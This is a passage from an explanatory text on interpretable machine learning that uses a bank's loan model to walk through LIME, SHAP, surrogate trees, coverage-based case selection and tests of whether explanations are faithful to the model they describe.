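Someone who reads only one model may miss some such faults. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* shows three additive models of the COMPAS data that are about equally accurate but show very different relationships between the inputs and the prediction. One model might show a suspicious effect clearly while another spreads it over several inputs, so it's worth reading more than one.

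### Measuring the cost on the bank's own loans

Published averages can't tell a bank what a readable model would cost on its own data, so it has to fit both kinds and compare them:

1. Set aside some recent loans for a final test.
2. Fit several black boxes to the rest, and pick the best. Rudin accepts black boxes for this purpose, as a baseline.
3. Fit readable models within the reader's time limit, and pick the best of these too. Schneider and Thomas, in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, automate part of this search. Their method produces a range of models that trade performance against the number of inputs, the number of interactions between them, and the number of effects that change direction.
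4. Run the two chosen models on the final test loans, and count the loans that only one of them gets wrong.

If only the readable model is wrong on *b* loans, only the black box is wrong on *c*, and there are *n* test loans, the readable model's extra error is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. An approximate 95 per cent interval is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Suppose a readable model and a less readable one are tested on the same 2,000 loans. The readable model alone gets 130 wrong, and the other model alone gets 90 wrong. The readable model's error rate is therefore two percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 3.45 points. For a bank with 10,000 applicants a year, that is about 55 to 345 extra mistakes a year.

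The cost of the extra mistakes depends on whether they are bad loans or wrong refusals. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank $4,000 and a wrong refusal costs it $500 in lost interest. The extra mistakes would then cost between $27,500 and $172,500 a year if all were refusals, and between $220,000 and $1.38 million if all were bad loans. The bank should therefore calculate the cost of each model's decision on every test loan, and put the interval on the average difference in cost between the models. It can then compare the result with what it expects to save through faster checks, fewer disputes and faults that its staff catch early.

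The interval accounts only for chance in which loans ended up in the test. It doesn't account for a recession, or for the people the bank turned down, since the bank never saw whether they would have repaid. As with the asthma patients, earlier decisions shaped the data. If the interval is too wide for the bank to decide, it can test more loans. It can also read the 130 cases that only the small model got wrong, which may reveal a question that should be added to the tree.

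## Choosing which parts of a large model's behaviour to show

Suppose the forest of 500 trees does enough better on the test loans that the bank keeps it. Nobody will read its 512,000 leaves, so the bank has to choose what to leave out. It can explain only one applicant's result. It can fit a small model that imitates the whole forest, which covers every applicant but gives some of them a different result from the forest's. Or it can explain a few cases, chosen to show as much of the forest's behaviour as possible.

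### A linear model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction. It works with any model that a computer can run, including a secret one:

1. Describe the case in terms the reader understands, such as the words in an email or an applicant's answers on a form. The model itself may use other inputs.
2. Make thousands of altered versions, for example by deleting random words or switching random answers.
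3. Run the large model on every version and record the outputs.
4. Give each version a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model with at most *K* inputs to the outputs, so that versions with more weight count for more.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

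where *f* is the large model and π stands for the weights. *L* adds up the squared differences between *f* and *g* over all the versions, each multiplied by its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity penalty Ω to zero for up to *K* inputs and to infinity beyond that, which makes *K* a strict limit on length.

If a model has only two yes-or-no inputs, missed payment and high debt, an applicant with both has four possible versions of her application, including the original. If σ is set so that switching one answer halves a version's weight, switching both reduces it to a sixteenth, because the formula squares the distance. With each version used once, the best linear model starts at −4% and adds 27 percentage points for a missed payment and 35 for high debt.

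| Version | Model's risk of default | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debt (the applicant) | 60% | 58% |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 23% |
| High debt only | 28% | 31% |
| Neither | 20% | −4% |

The estimate is within about three points for the applicant and for anyone who differs from her in one answer, but it makes no sense for people with neither problem. LIME keeps the direction and rough size of each effect near this applicant, but omits the fact that the two problems are much worse together than apart. With 30 inputs and *K* = 3, it would also omit 27 of the inputs.

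A reader can't tell from the three remaining numbers where they stop applying. *Nothing Else Matters (2016)* raises this problem and proposes rules as explanations, such as "if the applicant has a missed payment and high debt, the model refuses". The rule has to hold for nearly all altered versions of the input that meet its conditions, so the reader can see which cases it covers.

LIME is fast enough for routine use on a random forest. With 5,000 altered versions, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, though a large image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the terms used in the explanation may be unable to express what the model does. For example, highlighting patches of a picture can't show that a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia. Second, if the model's output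 is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear model will fit. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered versions, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the reader that measurement.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

SHAP also gives each input a number, but it compares the applicant with the average applicant. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The value of input *i* is

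φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the second bracket is how much that average changes when input *i* also becomes known.

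For the two-input model, suppose that half of all applicants have a missed payment, half have high debt, and the two are unrelated. The average risk is (60 + 20 + 28 + 20)/4 = 32 per cent. Among people with a missed payment it is 40 per cent, and among people with high debt it is 44 per cent. The applicant's own risk is 60 per cent.

| Order of learning | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
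| Missed payment first | 32 to 40: +8 | 40 to 60: +20 |
| High debt first | 44 to 60: +16 | 32 to 44: +12 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +12 | +16 |

The SHAP values add up to 28, the gap between her risk and the average. LIME gave 27 and 35 for the same applicant and model. Neither method has made a mistake, because LIME estimates how the predicted risk changes for applicants similar to her when an answer switches, while SHAP divides up the gap between her risk and the average.

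Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction among the inputs that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. They also find weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, which it does not do with its usual weights.

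Even with these conditions, the applicant can't answer her question from her SHAP values. Suppose a second model gives a risk of 60 per cent for both problems, 28 for a missed payment only, 36 for high debt only and 4 for neither. Its average is also 32 per cent, and her SHAP values are again +12 and +16. If the bank lends to anyone below 30 per cent, a clean payment record would have got her the loan under the first model (28 per cent) but not under the second (36 per cent), even though her SHAP values are the same under both.

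A value of zero is also easy to misread. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, so someone with average debt gets zero for debt even if the model relies heavily on debt.

With 30 inputs, an exact calculation involves more than a billion sets, so programs estimate the values from samples. Many of the estimates assume that the inputs are unrelated, so they average over applicants who could not exist. The result is still 30 numbers, which is more than most applicants will read. If the bank prints only the largest three, it can also print the total for the other 27, so that the printed numbers still add up to the full sum. But a total of +2 could come from one input at +20 and another at −18, so the bank should also state the largest value that it left out.

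### A small copy of the whole model

A surrogate tree covers every applicant. The bank runs the forest on many applications and fits a small tree to the forest's decisions instead of to the actual repayments. Researchers call this kind of copying "model distillation".

Fitting a tree to the forest rather than to old loans helps mainly because the forest can label as many applications as the bank likes, including invented ones. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used this to avoid a shortage of cases deep in the tree. In one of their tests, a forest predicted diabetes risk from 384 inputs, and there were only 404 patients to train on. A tree that split those patients evenly among 32 leaves would have about 13 in each. Their program estimates how the inputs are distributed. At every leaf, it generates 1,000 new patients who would reach that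 leaf, labels them with the forest, and uses the labels to choose the next question. It stops when the tree reaches a size set by the user.

In six comparisons using medical data, the extracted trees matched the large model with scores of 0.842 to 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. They scored 0.003 to 0.082 higher than ordinary greedy trees in every comparison. The questions in the trees were less consistent from one run to the next. Two trees extracted from the same diabetes forest had the same question in 52 per cent of corresponding places when 2,000 patients were generated per leaf, and in 67 per cent with 20,000. As with trees retrained on new loans, a regulator shouldn't treat the questions in one version as fixed features of the forest.

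A tree that agrees closely with the forest can also be inaccurate. The diabetes forest scored only 0.24 at predicting actual outcomes, so a perfect copy of it would predict them just as poorly. As with the postcode rule, close agreement doesn't show that the tree uses the same inputs as the forest, a problem that *How do I fool you? (2019)* attributes to correlated inputs. The bank has to test separately whether the tree and the forest use the same inputs.

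Suppose the bank's forest approves 80 per cent of applicants, and the bank fits surrogate trees of several sizes. These figures are invented:

| Leaves | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the forest | 80% | 85% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 98% |

The forest approves 80 per cent of applicants, so a tree with one leaf, which approves everybody, agrees with it 80 per cent of the time. The tree with eight leaves agrees 93 per cent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because it removes only 13 of the 20 points of disagreement. Among 10,000 applicants, 700 would get an explanation for the opposite of the decision they received. Before the bank sends an applicant a path from the tree as an explanation, it should check that the tree and the forest reach the same decision, and it should use another kind of explanation for the 700 where they don't.

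High agreement also suggests that the bank may not need the forest. A surrogate can be wrong about repayment only where the forest is wrong or where the two disagree, so the eight-leaf tree's error is at most seven points above the forest's and could be lower. *Concept Tree (2019)* describes an early surrogate method, TREPAN, whose trees predicted new cases better than trees fitted directly to the data. The bank should therefore test its surrogates on real loans alongside its other readable models.

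### The reader's patience as a number

Someone who wants to know how the forest behaves in general could read LIME explanations for many applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues use *B* for the number of explanations a person is willing to read. Their method, submodular pick, chooses the *B* cases whose explanations together show as many important inputs as possible.

It starts with an explanation matrix *W*, which has a row for each case and a column for each input. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the absolute value of input *j*'s weight in the explanation of case *i*. The table shows five applicants whose explanations contain at most three inputs each.

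| Applicant | Missed payments | Debt | Years in job | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 36 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Importance | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The importance *I*ⱼ of an input is the square root of its column total, so an input that affects many explanations counts for more. The coverage of a set of cases *V* is

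*c*(*V*) = the sum of *I*ⱼ over every input *j* with a weight above zero in at least one case in *V*.

Each input counts only once, even if several of the chosen cases include it. The five inputs together total 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20.

Let *B* = 2. The program is greedy, so it first picks the case with the highest coverage. Applicant 1 covers 6 + 5 + 4 = 15, applicant 2 covers 13, applicant 3 covers 7, applicant 4 covers 11 and applicant 5 covers 10, so it picks applicant 1. Applicants 4 and 5 would now add nothing, because the reader has already seen all their inputs. Applicant 2 would add savings, worth 2, and applicant 3 would add age, worth 3. The program therefore picks applicant 3, bringing total coverage to 18.

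The best pair is applicants 2 and 3, which cover all five inputs for a score of 20, but the program had already picked applicant 1 at the first step. It could have tried all ten pairs, since there were only five applicants. With 1,000 applicants and *B* = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one.

However, the greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. Suppose the best set scores 20 and the program has reached 15. Adding all *B* cases of the best set would close the gap of 5, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*B* of it. The program always adds the case that raises the score most, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*B* of the gap. After *B* steps, at most (1 − 1/*B*)^*B* of the best score is missing, which is never more than 1/*e*. For *B* = 2 the same argument guarantees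 75 per cent, and in the example the program reached 90 per cent.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online, who had to choose the better of two models that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first model scored 94.0 per cent on the original test data and the second scored 88.6. But the first relied on coincidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, and on new web pages it scored only 57.3 per cent, against 69.0 for the second. Each person saw explanations of six messages, and each explanation showed at most six words. People picked the second model much more often when the method had chosen the messages than when the messages were random.

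In another test, people looked at ten explanations and marked words that the model should ignore. A round took an average of 3.6 minutes, or about 22 seconds per explanation, which gives a bank a starting point for setting *B*. At that speed, a senior underwriter with half an hour, including five minutes for instructions, could get through 68 explanations. But marking words is easier than judging a loan. At 45 seconds each, she would get through 33, so the bank should time her on a few explanations before setting *B*.

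### What coverage fails to measure

A coverage of 18 out of 20 means that the reader has seen the inputs that carry 90 per cent of the total importance. It doesn't mean that she understands 90 per cent of the forest's decisions, because an input counts as covered even if its weight in the chosen case is tiny, and the score doesn't measure how inputs combine.

Coverage also ignores whether an input raises or lowers the risk. In the four-line loan tree, a missed payment helped some applicants, which was the fault any loan officer would want to find. But if the program has already picked someone whom a missed payment hurt, adding an applicant whom it helped does not increase the score. A simple fix is to give each input two columns, one for weights that raise the risk and one for weights that lower it. The greedy method still works, with the same guarantee.

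Rare patterns also score badly. If savings matter to one applicant in a thousand, their column total is small, and a program with a low *B* will leave savings out. This suits a reader who wants to know what usually happens, but a regulator looking for discrimination against a small group needs some cases from that group, even if their coverage is low.

A third test by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much a few well-chosen cases can reveal. They deliberately trained a bad model on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the model might use, and 10 trusted the model. After seeing the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the model.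 However, the researchers could pick the two telling mistakes because they already knew the model's fault. A bank that doesn't know its forest's faults couldn't choose cases this way.

### Letting the reader set the size

*B* limits the number of cases, while other methods let the reader limit the size of an explanation of the whole model. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents one such method, MUSE, which explains a model with rules on two levels. The outer level divides people into groups, such as employees and the self-employed, and the inner level lists the rules for each group. The reader sets the maximum number of rules (20 in the tests), groups (5), and conditions in each part of a rule (7).

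Within the limits, the program searches for rules that agree with the large model as often as possible, use few conditions, and place each person under exactly one rule. The reader can also name inputs of interest. If the regulator names age, the outer level will divide applicants by age, and the inner rules will show how the forest treats each age group.

Finding the best rules is computationally hard, and the program is guaranteed to reach only about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee means little because the score includes large constants that keep it above zero, so an explanation with no rules at all would meet the guarantee unless the weights are very uneven. The measured agreement is better evidence than the guarantee.

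Lakkaraju and colleagues timed people who answered questions about a network that predicts depression, using different kinds of rules.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, with groups that match the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |
| MUSE, standard | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Ordinary rule set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 368.5 |

Only 11 people used the matched version, and 33 were split among the other three. The questions asked what the explanation implied for a patient, so the percentages measure how well people read the rules, not whether they could predict the network. Still, organizing the same kind of rules around the reader's question saved more than 80 seconds. A loan officer with two minutes would usually finish with the matched version but run out of time with the standard one.

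A reader who doesn't know how large an explanation to accept can ask for several and compare them. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, score every surrogate tree for its agreement with the model and for how easy it is to explain. A tree is Pareto-optimal if no other tree is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The reader sees only these trees, so choosing one with higher agreement means accepting one that is harder to explain.

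The ease score is higher for smaller trees and for trees that use inputs the user has marked as easier to understand. In an example about an aircraft on a runway, trees could have up to five questions. Time of day was worth 4 points, starting position 3 and clouds 1, while each unused question was worth 5. A tree that uses only clouds gets 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, and one that uses time of day and starting position gets 3 × 5 + 4 + 3 = 22. The paper describes this score as putting size first, but here the larger tree scores higher. That may suit a reader who finds two familiar questions easier than one obscure question.

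Proving that no better tree exists takes too long for many models, so their program checks only for better trees within a small distance of each candidate on both scores. A fast search finds good candidates, and a logic solver then looks for better trees within that distance. If there are none, the candidate is locally optimal. On two of the four main tests, an older program that looks for trees that are optimal among all possible trees found none in 20 minutes. The new program produced at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal.

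In the runway example, the solver raised one tree's agreement from 0.916 to 0.918 with no change in ease. The program had about 435 samples, so the improvement was a single sample. The program's statistical guarantee also allowed the measured agreement to be off by 25 percentage points. A reader is better off treating trees this close in agreement as equal and picking the one that makes more sense.

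### How fast agreement grows

Published results all show agreement rising with size, but at very different rates.

| Explanation | Size | Agreement with the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote of one-question trees, in *DeforestVis* | 3 trees | Over 97% |
| Two-level rules for the depression network | 5 groups | About 85% |
| LIME models for the same network | About 20 neighbourhoods | About 85% |
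| Surrogate tree in *LIMEtree* | No limit on depth | 100% |

The first row comes from *DeforestVis (2023)*, a tool that plots agreement against complexity and lets the user pick a point on the curve. Three questions can be enough for high agreement if the large model has learned something simple or gives nearly everyone the same output. The result in the last row is unimpressive because a tree of unlimited depth can give each data point its own leaf if necessary, as *LIMEtree (2020)* explains, and such a tree would be impractical to read.

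The two middle rows come from *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017), which describes an earlier version of MUSE. It also reports that rules with an average of ten conditions reached about 85 per cent agreement, while other methods needed at least 20 conditions. The 2019 paper gives about 80 per cent for what seems to be the same comparison, so these figures are rough. Ten conditions per rule is also a lot to read, since twenty such rules contain up to 200 conditions and would take almost 17 minutes at five seconds per condition.

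Some kinds of model behaviour take many leaves to copy. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation (2023)* compares four methods of building trees in which each leaf contains a small formula instead of a fixed answer. For all four, agreement with the original model still rose with the number of leaves. When two inputs interacted smoothly, the trees needed a very large number of leaves, because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. If the forest's predicted risk rises gradually with debt and the rise depends on income, a ten-leaf tree will be a crude copy however well the bank fits it.

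### The bank's choices in order

The bank first has to decide whether the reader needs an explanation of one case or of the whole model. A refused applicant needs one case. SHAP values can show what counted against her, relative to the average applicant. If she asks what would have got her the loan, a program can quickly test every change to a single item in her application on the forest itself. The regulator needs the whole model, so a surrogate tree or two-level rules are a better start. Some questions are about groups, such as how the forest treats young self-employed people. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, by Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, addresses these with a tree of explanations that covers single cases, groups of cases and the whole dataset.

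The next consideration is who will read the explanation, because the reader determines its vocabulary and the time available. The clerk has about 70 seconds after reading the application. She can't confirm the forest's calculation from any partial explanation, so the bank should have a second computer repeat it and ask her only to check that the three or four most influential inputs are correct. The underwriter has half an hour and knows what normal loans look like, so cases with explanations suit her. The regulator can spend days studying rules and then ask for cases that look suspicious.

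The underwriter's time sets an upper limit on *B*, and the coverage curve shows whether she needs that many explanations. In the example with five applicants, coverage is 15 with one explanation, 18 with two and 20 with three, and a fourth adds nothing. If she has time for 33 explanations but coverage stops rising at 12 explanations, the other 21 should go to cases that coverage doesn't capture, such as applicants from small groups, applicants for whom an input moved the prediction in an unusual direction, and applicants on whom the forest and its surrogate disagree.

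Then the bank has to say what it left out, in figures the reader can use. A LIME explanation should come with the number of inputs it omits and a measure of how well it fits nearby cases. A set of picked cases should come with a list of the inputs that appear in none of them. Two-level rules need a note about people whom no rule covers, who made up 2 to 5 per cent of the data in MUSE's tests. For the eight-leaf surrogate, the bank could write: "This tree gives the same decision as our model for 93 applicants in 100. Approving everyone would match it for 80 in 100." It should also print the agreement at each leaf, because a tree that agrees with the model for 93 per cent of all applicants may agree for only 60 per cent at a leaf that few applicants reach.

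## Testing whether a partial explanation is true of the model

Rudin argues that readers shouldn't trust a surrogate model just because it usually agrees with the black box it explains. If a bank reports that its surrogate, a decision tree, agrees with the black box for 90 applicants in 100, the tree is wrong about the black box for the other 10. A reader who can't tell which 10 those are has no reason to trust any single explanation, or the black box itself.

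Take 1,000 loan decisions, of which the forest approves 800 and refuses 200. These invented figures show one way for a surrogate tree to agree with it on 900 of them:

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Forest approves | 770 | 30 |
| Forest refuses | 70 | 130 |

The tree is wrong for 10 per cent of all applicants but for 35 per cent of those refused (70 of 200), who are the most likely to ask for reasons.

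The bank can find these 100 cases by running both models, so Rudin's argument applies most directly to someone who has only the tree, such as an outside critic. The other 900 cases are harder to check, because the tree may match the forest's decisions for the wrong reasons, as the postcode rule did.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

The dispute over ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS is about whether an explanation is true of the model it describes. According to Rudin, ProPublica's linear model gave weight to race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies, citing a critique by criminologists, that COMPAS itself seems to be nonlinear and may not use race.

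A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on the number of prior arrests:

| Prior arrests | Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Both groups average one prior arrest, and people with the same record always get the same score. But the best-fitting linear model adds 4 points for each arrest and another 1.8 points for belonging to group A. A straight line can't match the jump in score between one arrest and two, so the group term corrects for part of the error. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

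This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Its formula is secret, and Rudin claims only that it might not use race. Angelino and colleagues also found a higher rate of false predictions of arrest for black people, a separate complaint that doesn't depend on any linear model.

### Agreement on unfamiliar cases

Comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's is still the easiest test, and the bank can do it without waiting for anyone to repay a loan. The test should include some applications that look different from the bank's old loans.

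Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran this kind of test on small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They trained the networks on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It uses lists of numbers to determine how much weight to give each earlier symbol. The researchers simplified these lists, in one case by compressing each to four dimensions.

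A simplified model can make the original look either worse or better than it is. On new strings with familiar patterns of nesting, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still got nearly everything right, but the simplified version often differed from it, so anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to fail. Another simplification, which put all the weight on a single earlier symbol, matched the original except on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

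The researchers found a similar gap in networks they trained on Java code. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go code, but it was not lower on Java code with deeper nesting. It fell furthest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In those cases, simplifying one component cut agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplified versions keep only the strongest patterns, which are enough for easy cases. They tested small networks and simplified one component at a time, and they think simplifying several together might have larger effects.

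The bank could test its surrogate on applications from a region where it has just started lending, or on its existing files with every income cut by a fifth to imitate a recession. If the surrogate's agreement with the model drops from 93 to 80 per cent, the bank should report both figures.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation that stays the same when the model changes completely can't contain much information about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. In the second, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

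Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the model's parameters were random. Their maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but it no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

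*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp passed too. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can change with the parameters and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer image model and treats the large changes in the maps as a sign that they show which parts of the image the model uses, but the test can't establish that.

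The bank can run the same test on its forest by shuffling the outcomes among its old loans, training a second forest on them, and explaining both forests' predictions for the same applicants. If the two sets of explanations look alike, they don't depend on what the first forest learned about repayment.

### Planting a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to be faulty and checked whether explanations exposed the fault. They marked the training pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

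When the researchers knew which mark to look for, attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes. They were less effective for the blur, as were scores for how much a network relies on a concept the user names. Attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting the mark in some networks that ignored it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants detect a fault if they hadn't been warned that there might be one. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the marks were visible.

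*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a score for how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown faults, and argues that some may be effective. Even if it is right, the bank needs to know whether its own underwriters would notice such a fault. To test this, the bank could train a copy of the forest on data in which every loan with an application number ending in 7 defaulted. It could then show underwriters explanations from this copy and from a sound one, without mentioning the fault, and ask which model they would use.

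### Comparing methods with each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output.

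The researchers based measures on these habits. Suppose the top three inputs, in order, are missed payments, debt and years in the job for LIME, and debt, missed payments and savings for SHAP. Two of the three inputs appear on both lists, so the feature agreement is 2/3. No input has the same position on both, so the rank agreement is zero.

In a second study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

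Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example, LIME gave an applicant 35 points for high debt and SHAP gave the same applicant 16, and both were correct because they answered different questions. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since two methods can share a weakness, such as testing the model on applicants who could not exist. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. If a bank did this, the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the explanations are true. Krishna and colleagues note that people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

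### Asking people to predict the model

A useful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do next. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people study 16 cases with explanations, then predict the model's output for new cases. The new cases have no explanations, because one such as "refused because of high debt" would give away the answer. In counterfactual simulation, people see a case with its output and explanation, then predict what the output would be if the case is changed.

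*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five methods on text and tabular data, using both kinds of test. It found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict models of tabular data, and a prototype-based method helped in the counterfactual test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so the bank can't choose a method by asking its staff which one they like.

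*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies the same idea to explanations in words. An evaluator uses the explanation as a hypothesis to predict the model's behaviour in new situations. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, 11 of which are "what if" questions. Each explanation is tested on its own claims, so one that makes only a few simple claims may get an easier test. "The forest rejects applicants with no income" might score perfectly while leaving out nearly everything else the forest does. The paper therefore gives a separate score for how much an explanation conveys.

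### Why some attributions can't answer "what if"

An applicant who reads that debt counted against her will probably assume that paying some of it off would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some common attributions, this kind of inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The attribution is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output.
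- It is linear, so if the model just adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with many different behaviours further away.
- The average includes some cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of reasonable size meet the third.

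The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single input. The table shows the risk of default, in per cent, under three models whose only input is the share of income spent on debt repayments. Each share is equally common among applicants, and this applicant spends 40 per cent.

| Share of income | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 20 |
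| Model B | 5 | 10 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

All three models put her risk at 30 per cent, ten points above the average, so debt gets a score of +10 in each. Yet if she reduced her repayments to 30 per cent of her income, her risk would fall under model A, rise under model B and stay the same under model C.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any score and any pair of behaviours near the applicant. Suppose a reader uses only the attribution to decide whether the risk rises or falls with debt. Let *p* be her chance of being right in the worst case when it rises, and *q* the same when it falls. Then

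*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves this limit with *p* = *q* = 0.5. No way of reading the score can do better, because some pair of models has the same score, and the reader has to give the same answer for both.

This is a worst-case result. If the reader knows that the model is linear, the attribution does answer the question. Attributions might also work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so the researchers tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

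The theorem strictly applies only to models that can produce continuous curves, and the bank's forest produces steps. But the forest has the same problem, because a tree with five leaves can represent any of the three models in the table.

The mistake also occurs in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, but a criterion can have an effect even when its Shapley value is near zero.

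### Asking the model directly

The bank can answer the applicant's question by running the forest again with lower debt. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query when the user can state an exact question, and they prove how well it works for models whose output can't change faster than a known rate.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, in a model whose output changes by at most one unit per unit of input. Their formula implies that five random queries detect a sensitive model at least 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵) and never raise a false alarm. If ten inputs can change together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time.

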